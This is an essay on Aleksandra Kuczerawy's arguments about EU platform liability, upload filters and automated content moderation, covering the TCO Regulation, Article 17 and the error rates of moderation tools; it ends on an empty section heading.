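# Aleksandra Kuczerawy on automated content moderation and freedom of expression

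## Why Kuczerawy treats removal by platforms as a free speech problem

Content moderation means deciding which posts, videos and comments stay on an online service and which are removed, blocked or hidden. Human reviewers do some of this work and software does much of the rest. In the European Union, the law can make companies liable for what their users publish, and lawyers have disagreed since about 2000 over how that liability affects freedom of expression. Aleksandra Kuczerawy, a legal scholar in Belgium, argues that it leads companies to delete lawful speech, and that the legislature that created this incentive is partly responsible for those deletions.

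Kuczerawy is a senior fellow at KU Leuven's Centre for IT and IP Law, where she leads the Media Law research group, according to *Aleksandra Kuczerawy*, Católica Law's profile from her 2024–25 fellowship in Lisbon. In her doctoral thesis, *Private Enforcement of Public Policy* (2018), she compared removal procedures in countries from Finland to South Korea and asked which safeguards for speech the EU should add to its own. Intersentia published the thesis as a book, *Intermediary Liability and Freedom of Expression in the EU* (2019). In 2017 she also took part in an expert committee of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which all EU states belong. The committee drafted a recommendation to governments on internet intermediaries and a study on algorithms and human rights, according to The Portobello Bookshop's author note for the book.

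### The liability exemption and the incentive to remove

A hosting provider, such as a social network or a video site, stores content supplied by its users. Article 14 of the EU's 2000 E-Commerce Directive protected hosting providers from liability for their users' illegal content under certain conditions. The rule is now in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's general law on online intermediaries, which became fully applicable on 17 February 2024 (Busch, *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*).

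A host keeps the exemption as long as it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or information. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once the host knows, it keeps the exemption only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the content or disable access to it. A host that leaves the content up loses the exemption but is not automatically liable. A judge may then decide whether the content was illegal and whether national law makes the host liable for it.

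A host can gain knowledge of illegal content from its own searches, a public authority or a private complaint. Notice and action is the general term for procedures in which someone reports content and the host decides what to do about it. The E-Commerce Directive implied such a procedure but did not set one out. It encouraged self-regulation, and most member states copied its wording into national law. Kuczerawy writes in her 2017 article *The Power of Positive Thinking* that no self-regulation followed in most of these states. The Directive did not require hosts to hear from a user before deleting their post.

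An invented case shows where this leads. A user of a review site writes, truthfully, that she saw mice in a restaurant kitchen. The owner complains to the site that the review is defamatory, and the site cannot inspect the kitchen. Suppose its lawyer puts the chance of a judgment against the site at 5%, and the bill in that event at €20,000. Keeping the review then has an expected cost of €1,000. Deleting it costs perhaps €5 in staff time and lost traffic. The site saves money by deleting whenever

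*p* × *L* > *D*,

where *p* is the chance of being held liable, *L* the cost of liability and *D* the cost of deletion to the site. With these figures deletion pays as soon as *p* exceeds one in 4,000. The reviewer's interest in speaking, and the interest of diners in reading her, appear on neither side of the inequality. The site could write to her and get a better estimate of *p*, but that takes time and money, and the duty to act quickly discourages it.

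Kuczerawy makes the same argument without the arithmetic, saying that the most cautious course for a host is to act on any sign of illegality. In the 2017 article she called any real investigation of a complaint "usually non-existent"; her thesis a year later made the weaker claim that "in many cases" it is minimal at best. The rule clearly creates an incentive to delete, but how often hosts follow it is an empirical question. A host that deletes too freely may also lose users, which raises *D*.

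The DSA has since weakened the incentive to remove content in one respect. Under Article 16(3), a notice counts as giving the host knowledge only if a diligent host could tell that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. The complaint about the mice would probably fail that test, so the site could leave the review up without losing its exemption from liability. But it would still have to be confident enough in its reading of the law to rely on it.

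Liability that depends on knowledge also has defenders. Giancarlo Frosio, in *The Death of 'No Monitoring Obligations'*, concedes that it has considerable chilling effects on lawful speech, but finds that it has built-in protections for fundamental rights. A host that may wait for a notice does not need to inspect everything its users say. Kuczerawy grants that removal after notice has advantages. A false accusation can ruin a reputation long before a court rules on it, and a complaint to the host brings relief much sooner. She wants to keep the mechanism and add safeguards.

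### Interference by proxy

Kuczerawy argues that the state is involved even though nobody at the review site works for it. In a 2015 article in *Computer Law and Security Review*, she described the host as a private party "and possibly future defendant" whose arbitrary removal decisions can interfere with freedom of expression. Horten (2015) reproduces the passage in *Kuczerawy (2015) Intermediary liability & freedom of expression*. As a possible defendant, the host has a personal stake in the removal decisions it makes.

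By 2017 Kuczerawy was calling this arrangement "State interference by proxy". The legislature offers companies immunity in return for removing content, and so contributes to restrictions it never ordered. The thesis connects this to an older theory of gatekeepers, a term the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman used in 1986 for private parties who can stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. Kuczerawy argues that governments find gatekeepers useful because the immunity formally requires nothing of them. The state can therefore keep some control over online speech without having to defend itself against a charge of censorship.

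Kuczerawy saw a bolder version of this informal delegation in the Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online, which the European Commission announced with several technology companies in May 2016. No law required the companies to sign. *Free Expression and Internet Intermediaries*, another scholar's study of European regulation, supports her suspicion to some extent, since it finds a "coercive undertone" in the recent codes. *New Code of Conduct+* (CESIE, 2025) reports that the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services introduced a revised version in January 2025, and that the code is now part of the DSA framework. The state's role in the code is easier to see now that legislation covers it.

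Kuczerawy's main legal argument concerns removals that the state encourages through liability rules and notice-and-action procedures. It does not cover removals that platforms make under their own terms and conditions, which may forbid lawful material. She thinks it reasonable for a service to set rules that suit its business, such as a ban on nudity, but she fears that these private rules could slowly become the general standard for speech.

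### The test for a lawful restriction

A removal can interfere with freedom of expression and still be lawful, because the right is not absolute. In Europe it covers ideas that offend, shock or disturb, but Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions that are prescribed by law, pursue one of the aims listed in the article (such as protecting the reputation of others), and are necessary in a democratic society.

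The EU has not joined the Convention, so the legal standard for its legislation is the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the EU. Article 11 protects freedom of expression and information, and Article 52(1) sets the conditions for limiting it. Any limitation must be provided for by law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate. To be proportionate, it must be necessary and genuinely serve either a general interest that the EU recognises or the rights of others.

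In the restaurant example, protecting the owner's reputation is clearly a legitimate aim, but it is harder to show that removing the review was necessary. The site could have asked the reviewer for her side first, which would have protected an honest owner with less harm to an honest reviewer. Kuczerawy's proposals follow this reasoning. She uses the case law of the two European courts to derive five criteria for any removal procedure: quality of the law, protection of democratic society, a tailored response, procedural fairness and an effective remedy.

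### Whether human rights law reaches a private company

All of this assumes that human rights law is relevant to a review site, which a sceptic will deny. Angelopoulos writes in a study of platforms and copyright that the law of fundamental rights "binds State authorities, not private actors". A company also has its own rights to property and to conduct its business, which include considerable freedom to choose what it hosts.

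The European Court of Human Rights has given this objection some support. In *Appleby and others v. the United Kingdom*, the owners of a shopping centre had stopped campaigners from setting up a stand and handing out leaflets. The Court held that Article 10 does not give people a "freedom of forum" on private property, and noted that the campaigners had other ways to reach the public. In *Melnychuk v. Ukraine*, it held that privately owned newspapers must be free to decide which articles and letters they print. A user whose post is removed from one platform can often publish it on another, which would probably count against a complaint under the reasoning in *Appleby*.

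Kuczerawy argues that the state has a duty to protect speech from private interference. Under the doctrine of positive obligations, a state must take steps to protect speech from private parties as well as refrain from censorship. The European Court of Human Rights applied the doctrine to freedom of expression in *Fuentes Bobo v. Spain* and *Özgür Gündem v. Turkey*, and in *Costello-Roberts v. the United Kingdom* it held that a state cannot escape responsibility by delegating its obligations to private bodies. The Court has also used the doctrine to limit what property owners may do. In *Khurshid Mustafa and Tarzibachi*, a landlord had ended a tenancy because the tenants would not take down a satellite dish they used to watch television from their home country, and the Court found that the state had failed to protect their right to receive information.

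For EU law, Kuczerawy relies on a parallel line of cases at the Court of Justice of the EU. In the clearest, *Coty Germany*, German law let a bank refuse unconditionally to identify a customer after a trademark infringement. The Court found that so broad a refusal obstructed the effective exercise of the right to property. Kuczerawy reasons that if the Charter can require an effective remedy for a trademark owner, it can also require one for a speaker. Her argument is plausible, but it is an analogy, since the judges in *Coty* were protecting property and the Strasbourg cases did not concern a host that deleted a post to avoid liability. Paul Lemmens, a judge at the European Court of Human Rights when he wrote the foreword to Kuczerawy's book, endorsed her safeguards as realistic and added that the criteria cannot bind private parties in exactly the way they bind public bodies.

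Kuczerawy therefore asks the state to attach procedural safeguards to a removal system that it set up itself. This is narrower than the phrase "interference by proxy" may suggest, since she does not ask the state to force hosts to carry every lawful post. Angelopoulos's remark fits this position quite well, because she made it while criticising proposals that would have pushed platforms toward copyright filters. She argued that some companies' voluntary use of such filters does not settle whether the law may press the others to use them.

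A later judgment supports Kuczerawy's argument more than any of these cases. Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes certain platforms liable for their users' infringing uploads unless they meet set conditions. *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?* recounts the Court of Justice's April 2022 ruling on the provision. The Court held that Article 17 limits users' freedom of expression, even though private companies do the blocking, but that its safeguards justify the limitation. It therefore accepted that a law can restrict speech through a platform. But Article 17 puts much more pressure on platforms than the ordinary liability exemption does, so the ruling leaves open whether the exemption's weaker incentive to remove content also counts as an interference.

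### Matching and prediction

In the case of the review site, people made both the complaint and the decision. On a large platform, software often flags the content and sometimes also decides whether to remove it. It uses one of two methods, which fail in different ways.

Matching compares content with a database of items that someone has already identified. The software reduces each known item to a digital fingerprint, a compact code that stays much the same when a user crops or compresses the file. It then computes a fingerprint for every new upload and searches the database for one that is close enough. If a record company has supplied a song, the software can find it in the background of a holiday video. The match establishes that the recording is the same, but not whether this use of it is unlawful.

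Prediction deals with content that nobody has identified before. Developers train a model on examples that people have labelled, and the model then gives each new post a score that estimates how likely the post is to break a rule. The platform chooses the score at which it acts. For example, a platform that removes everything scoring above 0.90 for hate speech would remove a new comment that scores 0.93. A lower threshold would catch more hate speech but also remove more lawful comments.

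An upload filter, which is software that checks content during upload and can block it, may use either method. Guzel argues that platforms need such tools to comply with Article 17 of the Copyright Directive, and that the tools often restrict users' expression disproportionately. The tools also matter for the older exemption, because a host can acquire knowledge through its own searches. A host that uses a detection tool may therefore face the same choice as the review site many thousands of times a day.

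### The argument as a chain

Kuczerawy makes her case against automated moderation in the thesis, the 2015 and 2017 articles, and later articles about monitoring and "stay-down" duties, which require a host to keep removed content from returning. The researchportal.be page *Aleksandra Kuczerawy* lists these works. The account below is a reconstruction from several of them, with the steps in logical order.

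1. EU law rewards hosts for detecting and removing illegal content, and in some areas requires them to do so.
2. At the scale of a large platform, only automated tools can do the detecting.
3. These tools misjudge context, so they flag lawful speech along with illegal speech.
4. Where a flag leaves room for doubt, the threat of liability makes the host err toward removal.
5. Remedies come too late to repair the damage, or the people who review the decision apply the platform's terms and conditions where they should apply the law.
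6. The resulting interference with freedom of expression is therefore disproportionate, and the legislature shares responsibility for it.

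## Filters required by law and the ban on general monitoring

Kuczerawy first argues that EU law rewards hosts for finding illegal content and sometimes requires them to look for it. But Article 15 of the E-Commerce Directive forbade member states to impose on hosts a general obligation to monitor the information they store or to search actively for signs of illegal activity. The ban is now in Article 8 of the DSA. It restricts what states may require, so a company may still choose to scan everything on its service.

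The Directive did not define "general". Its recitals made the term less clear, as Kornelius points out in *Prior filtering obligations after Case C-401/19*. The recitals allow monitoring obligations "in a specific case" and suggest that states may impose duties of care on hosts to detect and prevent illegal activities.

### SABAM v Netlog

The Court of Justice worked out the difference case by case. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), it held that a platform cannot be required to monitor all its customers' data, although a court may order it to suspend a particular offender. In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), a Belgian association of authors, composers and publishers sought an injunction requiring the social network Netlog to install a copyright filter. The filter would have checked almost everything Netlog's users stored there, indefinitely, to prevent any future infringement. The Court called this general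 monitoring and added that the filter might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content, and so undermine users' freedom of information.

SABAM's filter was broad in the users, content and time it covered, so the judgment did not make clear which kind of breadth made the monitoring general. A filter that looks for only ten songs still has to check every upload, and lawyers have disagreed since the judgment about whether the ban covers such a filter.

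### Kuczerawy's objection to the 2018 draft

The dispute became urgent in September 2018, when the European Commission proposed the TCO Regulation on terrorist content. Kuczerawy (2018) examined the draft in *The proposed Regulation on preventing the dissemination of terrorist content online*, a paper funded by the digital rights organisation Center for Democracy and Technology.

The draft let national authorities issue removal orders, which a host had to obey within one hour. A host that systematically failed to do so risked a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. Authorities could also refer an item to the host, which would check it against its own terms and conditions and decide whether to remove it. Kuczerawy objected that an hour leaves little time to question an order, and that the draft did not explain how content would be restored after a successful appeal. A court might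 take months or years to reverse a removal.

She mainly criticised Article 6 of the draft, on "proactive measures". It required all hosts to take such measures where appropriate. A host that had received a final removal order also had to report to the authority on what it was doing to stop known terrorist content from returning and to detect new terrorist content. If the authority found this insufficient, it could ask for more, and if the two did not agree, it could impose additional measures. Under Recital 19, this should not "in principle" lead to general monitoring, but authorities could derogate from the ban, through "specific, targeted measures", for overriding reasons of public security.

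Kuczerawy replied that the word "specific" described the technology, not the monitoring. She used a definition from Angelopoulos, under which specific monitoring would follow a particular person or group. A host looking for terrorist videos cannot know in advance which uploads contain them, so however narrow the target, the host "must still monitor all uploads to catch it". In her view, the range of content the host searches determines whether monitoring is general, regardless of what it is searching for.

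Kuczerawy describes correctly how filters work, and her interpretation of the ban closely follows *SABAM v Netlog*, where the Court stressed that the filter would cover nearly all data and all users. Her further point, that recital 19 contradicted existing law because Article 15 has no exceptions, is weaker. The E-Commerce Directive is ordinary legislation, so the EU legislature can depart from it in a later regulation. That regulation must still comply with the Charter, so the stronger objection to recital 19 is that filtering everyone's uploads may restrict expression disproportionately.

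### Two meanings of "general"

The main reply to Kuczerawy came in July 2021 from Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, an Advocate General at the Court of Justice, in Poland's challenge to Article 17 of the Copyright Directive. Advocates General give the Court an independent opinion before it rules, and the judges are free to disagree. According to Wolters Kluwer's *On the necessity of filtering online content and its limitations*, he argued that whether a duty is general depends on the content a host must look for, not on how much information it processes to find it. He thought any other reading would ignore technological developments and frustrate efficient ways of fighting infringement.

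Suppose a platform receives a million uploads a day and the law tells it to block copies of 50 known videos. Kuczerawy would call this duty general because the platform has to check all million uploads, while the Advocate General would call it specific because the platform is searching for only 50 videos. The table applies both tests to four possible duties.

| Duty | What the host examines | What it looks for | Kuczerawy's test | Advocate General's test |
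|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch one user's account | One account | Anything illegal | Specific | Unclear |
| Match known videos | Every upload | Listed videos | General | Specific |
| Find posts identical or equivalent to one ruled illegal | Every post | One statement and close variants | General | Specific |
| Predict whether new content is terrorist | Every upload | Anything in a legal category | General | Probably general |

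A duty to watch one person's account for anything illegal would be general if the only test were what the platform must look for, even though the duty leaves every other user alone. The Advocate General seems unlikely to accept this result, so the amount of content searched probably has to matter too.

The two tests conflict on known videos. Matching doesn't require judging what a new video means, so the Advocate General can treat the duty as limited. Kuczerawy answers that the software still compares everyone's uploads with the database.

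The Court had already faced a similar conflict in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019). A Facebook user had shared an article about the Austrian Greens with a comment about one of their politicians, Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, and an Austrian court found the comment defamatory. The Court of Justice held that a court could also order Facebook to remove identical posts, as well as equivalent posts that convey essentially the same message, provided that Facebook can recognise them without assessing for itself whether they are lawful. To find copies posted by other people, Facebook has to search everyone's posts, so the duty is general under Kuczerawy's 2018 definition. The judgment came ten months after her paper, and she published a case note on it in 2020. Kornelius notes that the Court did not mention its earlier rulings on monitoring, which makes it hard to tell whether it had changed its mind about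 *SABAM* or thought the cases were different.

Kuczerawy's objection is strongest when filters must predict whether new content is illegal. Whether a new video is terrorist content can depend on who posted it and why, which can't be determined by checking a list of known items. The Advocate General would allow compulsory blocking only for identical or slightly altered copies of material that rightholders have identified, and would presume all other uploads lawful. The 2018 draft expected hosts to detect new terrorist content, so it would probably have failed both the Advocate General's test and Kuczerawy's.

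### Notice and stay down

The order in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* resembles a procedure called notice and stay down. In *From 'Notice and Take Down' to 'Notice and Stay Down'*, Kuczerawy (2019) describes how hosts under this procedure act continuously against both the content in a notice and future infringements involving "the same or merely similar content". She compares its safeguards for speech with those of other notice-and-action procedures.

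Under an ordinary removal procedure, the host's work ends once it has dealt with the item, whereas a stay-down duty also requires it to check every later upload against a list of the items notified so far. This duty is harder to meet when it covers "similar" content. An exact copy of a film clip is easy to find, but a similar clip may be a review or a parody, and a host that has to catch everything similar will catch some of those too.

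### How Article 17 leads to filters

Article 17 of the Copyright Directive turned a stay-down duty into legislation. It was Article 13 in the draft, on which Kuczerawy also wrote a chapter. Platforms such as YouTube lose the ordinary liability exemption for copyright works that their users upload. To escape liability, a platform must make its best efforts to obtain a licence and, once rightholders have supplied the necessary information, to keep specific works off the service. After a notice, it must remove the work and try to prevent its re-upload. The provision never mentions filters, but a large platform can do this only with software. Guzel adds that such software monitors all the data of all users for an unlimited time, which is almost exactly how the Court described SABAM's filter.

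Poland asked the Court to annul the provisions on preventing uploads, arguing that they made filters unavoidable and so violated freedom of expression. The Court ruled in April 2022 that the safeguards in Article 17 justify the limitation on this freedom. Quintais (2022) explains in *Between Filters and Fundamental Rights* that the Court agreed with Poland that the largest platforms have to use automatic filters, but interpreted the safeguards strictly.

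Under the ruling, platforms must ensure that lawful uses such as quotation and parody remain possible. This is an obligation of result, and it takes priority over the duty to make best efforts against infringement. France, Spain and Portugal had argued that complaints after blocking would protect users well enough. The Court disagreed and held that national law must first limit what filters may block. A filter is acceptable only if it can distinguish lawful from unlawful content without requiring the platform to make an independent assessment. The Court took this condition from *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, and it also keeps the duty from becoming general monitoring.

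Quintais concludes that platforms may automatically block only content that obviously infringes copyright, or content equivalent to it. This would rule out a proposal in the Commission's 2021 guidance to let rightholders "earmark" valuable, time-sensitive material, such as films before their release, for stricter blocking. The major platforms have admitted that their tools cannot assess context, so they can meet the Court's condition only by blocking less, for example by ignoring short extracts that might be quotations.

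The ruling goes against Kuczerawy's definition of general monitoring, because if examining every upload were enough to make a duty general, the Court could hardly have upheld Article 17 on any conditions. But the Court shared her concern about context and made the legality of filtering depend on it. Whether the same conditions apply to terrorist content or hate speech is unsettled. Quintais thinks they may help define general monitoring under the DSA, while Kornelius argues that platforms should block only clearly illegal content in other areas of law too.

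The legal scholar Martin Husovec, who calls this use of private companies "delegated enforcement", also defends some mandatory filtering. After the 2022 ruling, it is hard to argue that EU law forbids all such filtering.

### The case for compulsory detection

Supporters of compulsory detection say that notices come too late, because a user has to see a beheading video before she can report it. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter regulation of social media, also doubts that reporting works. In *notice and (NO) action* (2021), it combined six monitoring reports and found that very large platforms had removed on average only 42% of the illegal content that users reported. For "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports platforms treat as more reliable, the figure was 62%. Since these platforms already filter uploads, the group wanted the DSA to require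 them to do so, with strict rules on transparency and auditing. It argued that this would protect users' civil liberties better than trusting companies to filter voluntarily.

The figures support the proposal less than they seem to, because they concern content that someone had already found and reported. They show platforms declining to act, which a duty to detect more content would not correct. But they also count against Kuczerawy's description of hosts as deleting content at any sign of illegality.

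Speed is a better argument for requiring filters. In 2019 a terrorist streamed his attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, on social media, and the recording has since inspired other attackers. *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on interviews with 62 officials, company employees and outside experts. Interviewees in every group accepted that platforms have to act quickly to stop footage like this from going viral. The need for speed supports matching copies of a known recording, but it gives much less support to a duty to predict which new posts are terrorist content.

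### What the adopted regulation changed

The EU adopted the TCO Regulation in 2021, and it has applied since June 2022. Kuczerawy, UN experts, civil society, companies and other academics had criticised the draft, and according to FRA their criticism led to significant changes.

The largest change concerns proactive measures, which the final text calls "specific measures". Under Article 5, a host must take them only if an authority has designated it as "exposed" to terrorist content, for example because it received two or more final removal orders within 12 months. The authority can find a host's measures insufficient, but the host chooses which ones to use. Article 5(8) repeats the ban on general monitoring and adds that authorities may not oblige a host to use automated tools. The final text drops the derogation in recital 19. If a host uses automated tools, it must provide human oversight.

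This formally answers Kuczerawy's main objection, but hosts still face pressure to automate. FRA reports that experts from all the groups it interviewed expected Article 5 to push hosts strongly toward automated tools, because the results it calls for are hard to achieve without them. Some interviewees thought that it encourages general monitoring for the same reason. The Court looked beyond the wording of Article 17 to what platforms would have to do in practice, and a court could do the same with Article 5, though the express rule against requiring automated tools would make it harder to show that Article 5 requires them in effect.

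Her other criticisms had less effect. The final regulation kept the one-hour deadline. Authorities must now normally give a host information about the procedure 12 hours before its first order, and a host may delay if an order contains manifest errors or technical problems prevent removal, but not because it thinks the content is lawful. The final definition of terrorist content is tied more closely to criminal offences and protects journalism, research, education and art, but it still includes "glorification", which FRA wants the Commission to reconsider. The operative text no longer contains rules on referrals, but a recital leaves authorities free to keep sending referrals.

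### Orders and specific measures in practice

FRA's findings on removal orders largely support what Kuczerawy wrote about the deadline. Some large companies try to review the content first, but often have to remove it before they get answers to their questions. Smaller companies tend to trust the authorities. Some officials said they accept delays of up to 24 hours, which suggests that not every order is as urgent as the one-hour rule implies. Courts take part in issuing orders in only a few member states. FRA recommends allowing hosts with well-founded doubts to challenge an order before removing anything. It also warns that its interviews do not represent the EU as a whole.

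There is much less experience with specific measures. Germany designated SoundCloud as exposed in 2023, after two removal orders. Ireland designated TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram in late 2024, by which time TikTok had received 191 orders and Instagram 23. The Irish duties took effect only in 2025, so most of what FRA's interviewees said about filtering under Article 5 was a prediction. Some of the officials who will supervise the measures said that national law gives them no role in checking the effects on fundamental rights, and others doubted they had the training. heise's *Federal Criminal Police Office* reports that Germany's Federal Network Agency has already opened a fine procedure against one provider for allegedly doing too little against terrorist content.

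The number of orders varies widely between countries. The consultancy Ecorys, which evaluated the Dutch implementing law, counted about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025, and hosts obeyed nearly all of them within the hour. Irish police issued one order in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*.

The Commission's evaluation of the Regulation, due in 2026, appeared at the end of November. InfoEUROPA's *Evaluación Reglamento sobre contenidos terroristas en línea* (2026) lists it as COM(2026) 643. According to The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026), member states issued more than 3,400 removal orders between July 2023 and October 2026 and sent almost 190,000 referrals. As of April 2025, 92% of removal orders had led to the content being removed.

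The authorities thus made about 56 referrals for every order, although orders are the route with legal safeguards. Kuczerawy had warned in 2018 that in a referral, authorities ask companies to judge content by their own rules, which may forbid lawful speech. FRA found that some hosts may remove referred content without a meaningful assessment because they expect an order to follow.

The 92% removal rate shows that hosts usually comply with orders, but some of those orders may have been wrong. Nobody had challenged one in court when FRA did its research. According to heise, Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received objections to six orders, and all six objections succeeded. People are most likely to object to orders that look wrong, so we can't estimate an error rate from these six cases, but they show that authorities sometimes order the removal of content that should have stayed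 up.

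## Why automated tools remove lawful speech

Even a filter that the law permits may delete lawful posts. In her 2018 paper on the draft TCO Regulation, Kuczerawy argued that this was bound to happen when filters were used to detect new terrorist content. People cannot find such content at the scale of a large platform, she reasoned, so hosts would have to use artificial intelligence (AI), which would have to distinguish propaganda from journalism, research or teaching that contains the same images.

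Kuczerawy cited the European Commission's own impact assessment as evidence of the tools' limits. The Commission admitted that tools still misidentified images, and it called language processing too "immature" to recognise illegal hate speech accurately. Kuczerawy added that the draft's definition of terrorist content made the task harder because it was broad and did not require the content to amount to a crime. The software would therefore have to separate incitement from radical but lawful opinion without a clear line between them. She considered wrongful removals "extremely probable".

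She returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence and Media* (2025), a Cambridge handbook chapter she wrote with Lidia Dutkiewicz, Noémie Krack and Peggy Valcke. They write that AI is "frequently inaccurate" because judging speech requires an understanding of culture, language, politics and the underlying facts. They also claim that weak tools and vaguely worded laws together encourage platforms to delete whenever they are in doubt. Researchers can test a tool's accuracy by comparing its flags with the right answers, but to confirm the claim about platforms, they would have to show that a platform had doubts about a post and deleted it anyway.

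### How many flags are wrong

"Frequently" is hard to interpret without a number, and a tool that rarely flags lawful posts can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. In an invented example, which is not Kuczerawy's, users publish 10 million posts, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are illegal. A tool that flags 99% of the illegal posts and 1% of the lawful ones would flag 9,900 illegal posts and 99,900 lawful posts, so only about 9% of its flags would be right.

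The share of flags that are right is

*r* × *c* / (*r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *f*),

where *r* is the share of posts that are illegal, *c* the share of illegal posts that the tool catches, and *f* the false alarm rate, meaning the share of lawful posts that it flags. The table keeps *c* at 99% and varies the other two.

| Share of posts that are illegal | False alarm rate | Illegal posts flagged | Lawful posts flagged | Flags that are right |
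|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9,900 | 99,900 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 99,000 | 99,000 | 50% |

A tenfold cut in false alarms improves the result as much as a tenfold rise in illegal content. Tools should therefore do better on posts that users have already reported than on all posts, since reported posts are more likely to be illegal. This supports Kuczerawy's concern about terrorist content, which is rare. But how many of the 99,900 flagged lawful posts are removed depends on whether anyone checks them.

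### What the platforms' figures measure

Facebook often removes content without such a check. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), it removed 23.8 million items of unpaid content in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automatically. The automated share varies greatly with the type of violation.

| Type of violation | Items removed | Removed by automation |
|---|---|---|
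| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 511,000 | 71% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% |

Meta relies least on automation for bullying and incitement, where a post's meaning depends heavily on who is speaking to whom. This fits Kuczerawy's view that software handles context badly, but it also suggests that people made most of the removals in those categories. Her concern applies more directly to the "dangerous organisations" category, which includes terrorist groups. Software made seven in ten removals there, although copies of known propaganda may account for many of them.

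These figures do not show how many removals were wrong. Article 15 of the DSA requires providers to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, and Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these down by EU language. These rates are hard to compare, partly because "error rate" can mean different things. In the first row of the earlier table, the tool wrongly flags 1% of lawful posts, but 91% of its flags are wrong. A platform might also count as errors only the decisions it reverses after a complaint. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users appealed, but users choose which decisions to appeal, so the rate for all decisions is probably lower.

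How a platform defines an error matters even more. According to the Commission, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms and conditions. A platform that measures accuracy against those terms will count the removal of a lawful post as correct if its terms forbid the post, so even a perfect score would not show that the tool leaves lawful speech alone.

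The reporting is also unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines eight large social media platforms' first reports on the Commission's common template, covering the second half of 2025. It found inconsistent and incomplete reporting at all eight. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Earlier research cited in the paper found that Facebook, Instagram and X reported extensive use of fully automated moderation, but their entries in the DSA's public database did not describe the decisions as fully automated. An error rate for automated decisions means little if a platform doesn't count those decisions consistently.

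### Context, training data and unclear rules

Kuczerawy and her co-authors group together several causes of error that have different remedies. A tool lacks context when the fact that makes a post lawful is outside the post or the tool cannot use that fact. For example, a journalist and a terrorist recruiter may publish the same video. FRA explains in its January 2026 report that a model that relies on the names of terrorist organisations may flag any post that mentions Hezbollah, including a news report. Its interviewees also described how software can mistake sarcasm or a historical reference for a call to violence. *Blurred Boundaries*, a 2025 study for the Dutch government by Van Ginkel, Mehra and colleagues, likewise concludes that algorithms alone are ill-suited to extremist content with an implicit message.

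Training data can cause errors even when a post contains everything a reader needs to judge it. If "Muslim" appears mostly in abusive training examples, a model may treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. FRA found this pattern when it tested detectors of offensive speech for a 2022 report. The algorithms overreacted to words such as "Muslim" and "Jew" and could miss offensive content that avoided certain terms. The tests are several years old, so they are better evidence of how such errors arise than of how common the errors are today.

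A shortage of data has similar effects. Interviewees in FRA's 2026 report said that tools work less well in many African and Asian languages and in languages with several dialects. FRA concluded that Muslims and Arabic speakers face a higher risk of wrongful removal. Arabic words can change meaning between dialects, and the lists of terrorist organisations platforms use consist mainly of jihadist groups. This finding rests on interviews, so it shows that specialists in different professions share the concern, but not how often such removals happen. One official told FRA that the authorities "cannot know how much legitimate content is taken down".

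An unclear rule is harder to fix, because better data won't settle what the rule means. Some officials told FRA that the TCO Regulation covers only jihadist content, while others use it against right-wing content too. A model trained on both groups' decisions would learn from contradictory examples. The unclear rule matters most for Kuczerawy's claim that the legislature shares responsibility, because the legislature writes the definition, whereas even a very clear law would not correct a tool's errors in interpreting Palestinian Arabic.

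### Who removed the posts in the examples

The 2025 chapter attributes several examples of wrongful removal to the limits of automated moderation. The examples support that claim only if software made the removal decisions.

YouTube removed many videos that activists and local news outlets had posted to document war crimes in Syria. Kuczerawy (2018) notes that the Commission's impact assessment cited a press report on these deletions as a case of misidentified images. Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, also attributes the removals to automation. Missing context is the likely cause, because footage of an atrocity looks the same whether someone posts it to celebrate the crime or to prove it. None of these accounts shows whether an employee checked the videos before YouTube removed them.

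The chapter also says that platforms deleted hundreds of posts condemning the eviction of Palestinians from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of Jerusalem. More is known about this case because the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility reviewed Meta's conduct during the crisis of May 2021. Both the automation and the people who ran it contributed to the failure. According to FRA's summary, Meta's block list wrongly included the hashtag #AlAqsa, which resembled the name of a listed terrorist organisation. The search software applied the list correctly and therefore hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Meta's classifier also appeared to make more mistakes in Palestinian Arabic, and some flagged posts may have gone to moderators who did not speak the dialect.

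The chapter does not establish whether people or software restricted the information about abortion. Abortion law differs between countries, so a platform that applies one rule everywhere will make mistakes with either.

The napalm photograph is the weakest example. In 2016 Facebook deleted a Norwegian journalist's post that contained the well-known picture of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in the Vietnam War. The chapter attributes the deletion to the tools' inability to recognise journalism, but doesn't show that a tool made the decision. A moderator who applied a ban on nudity literally would also have deleted the picture. Kuczerawy had also used the case in 2018, but to argue that platforms often restore a post only after a public outcry.

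### Under-removal and human error

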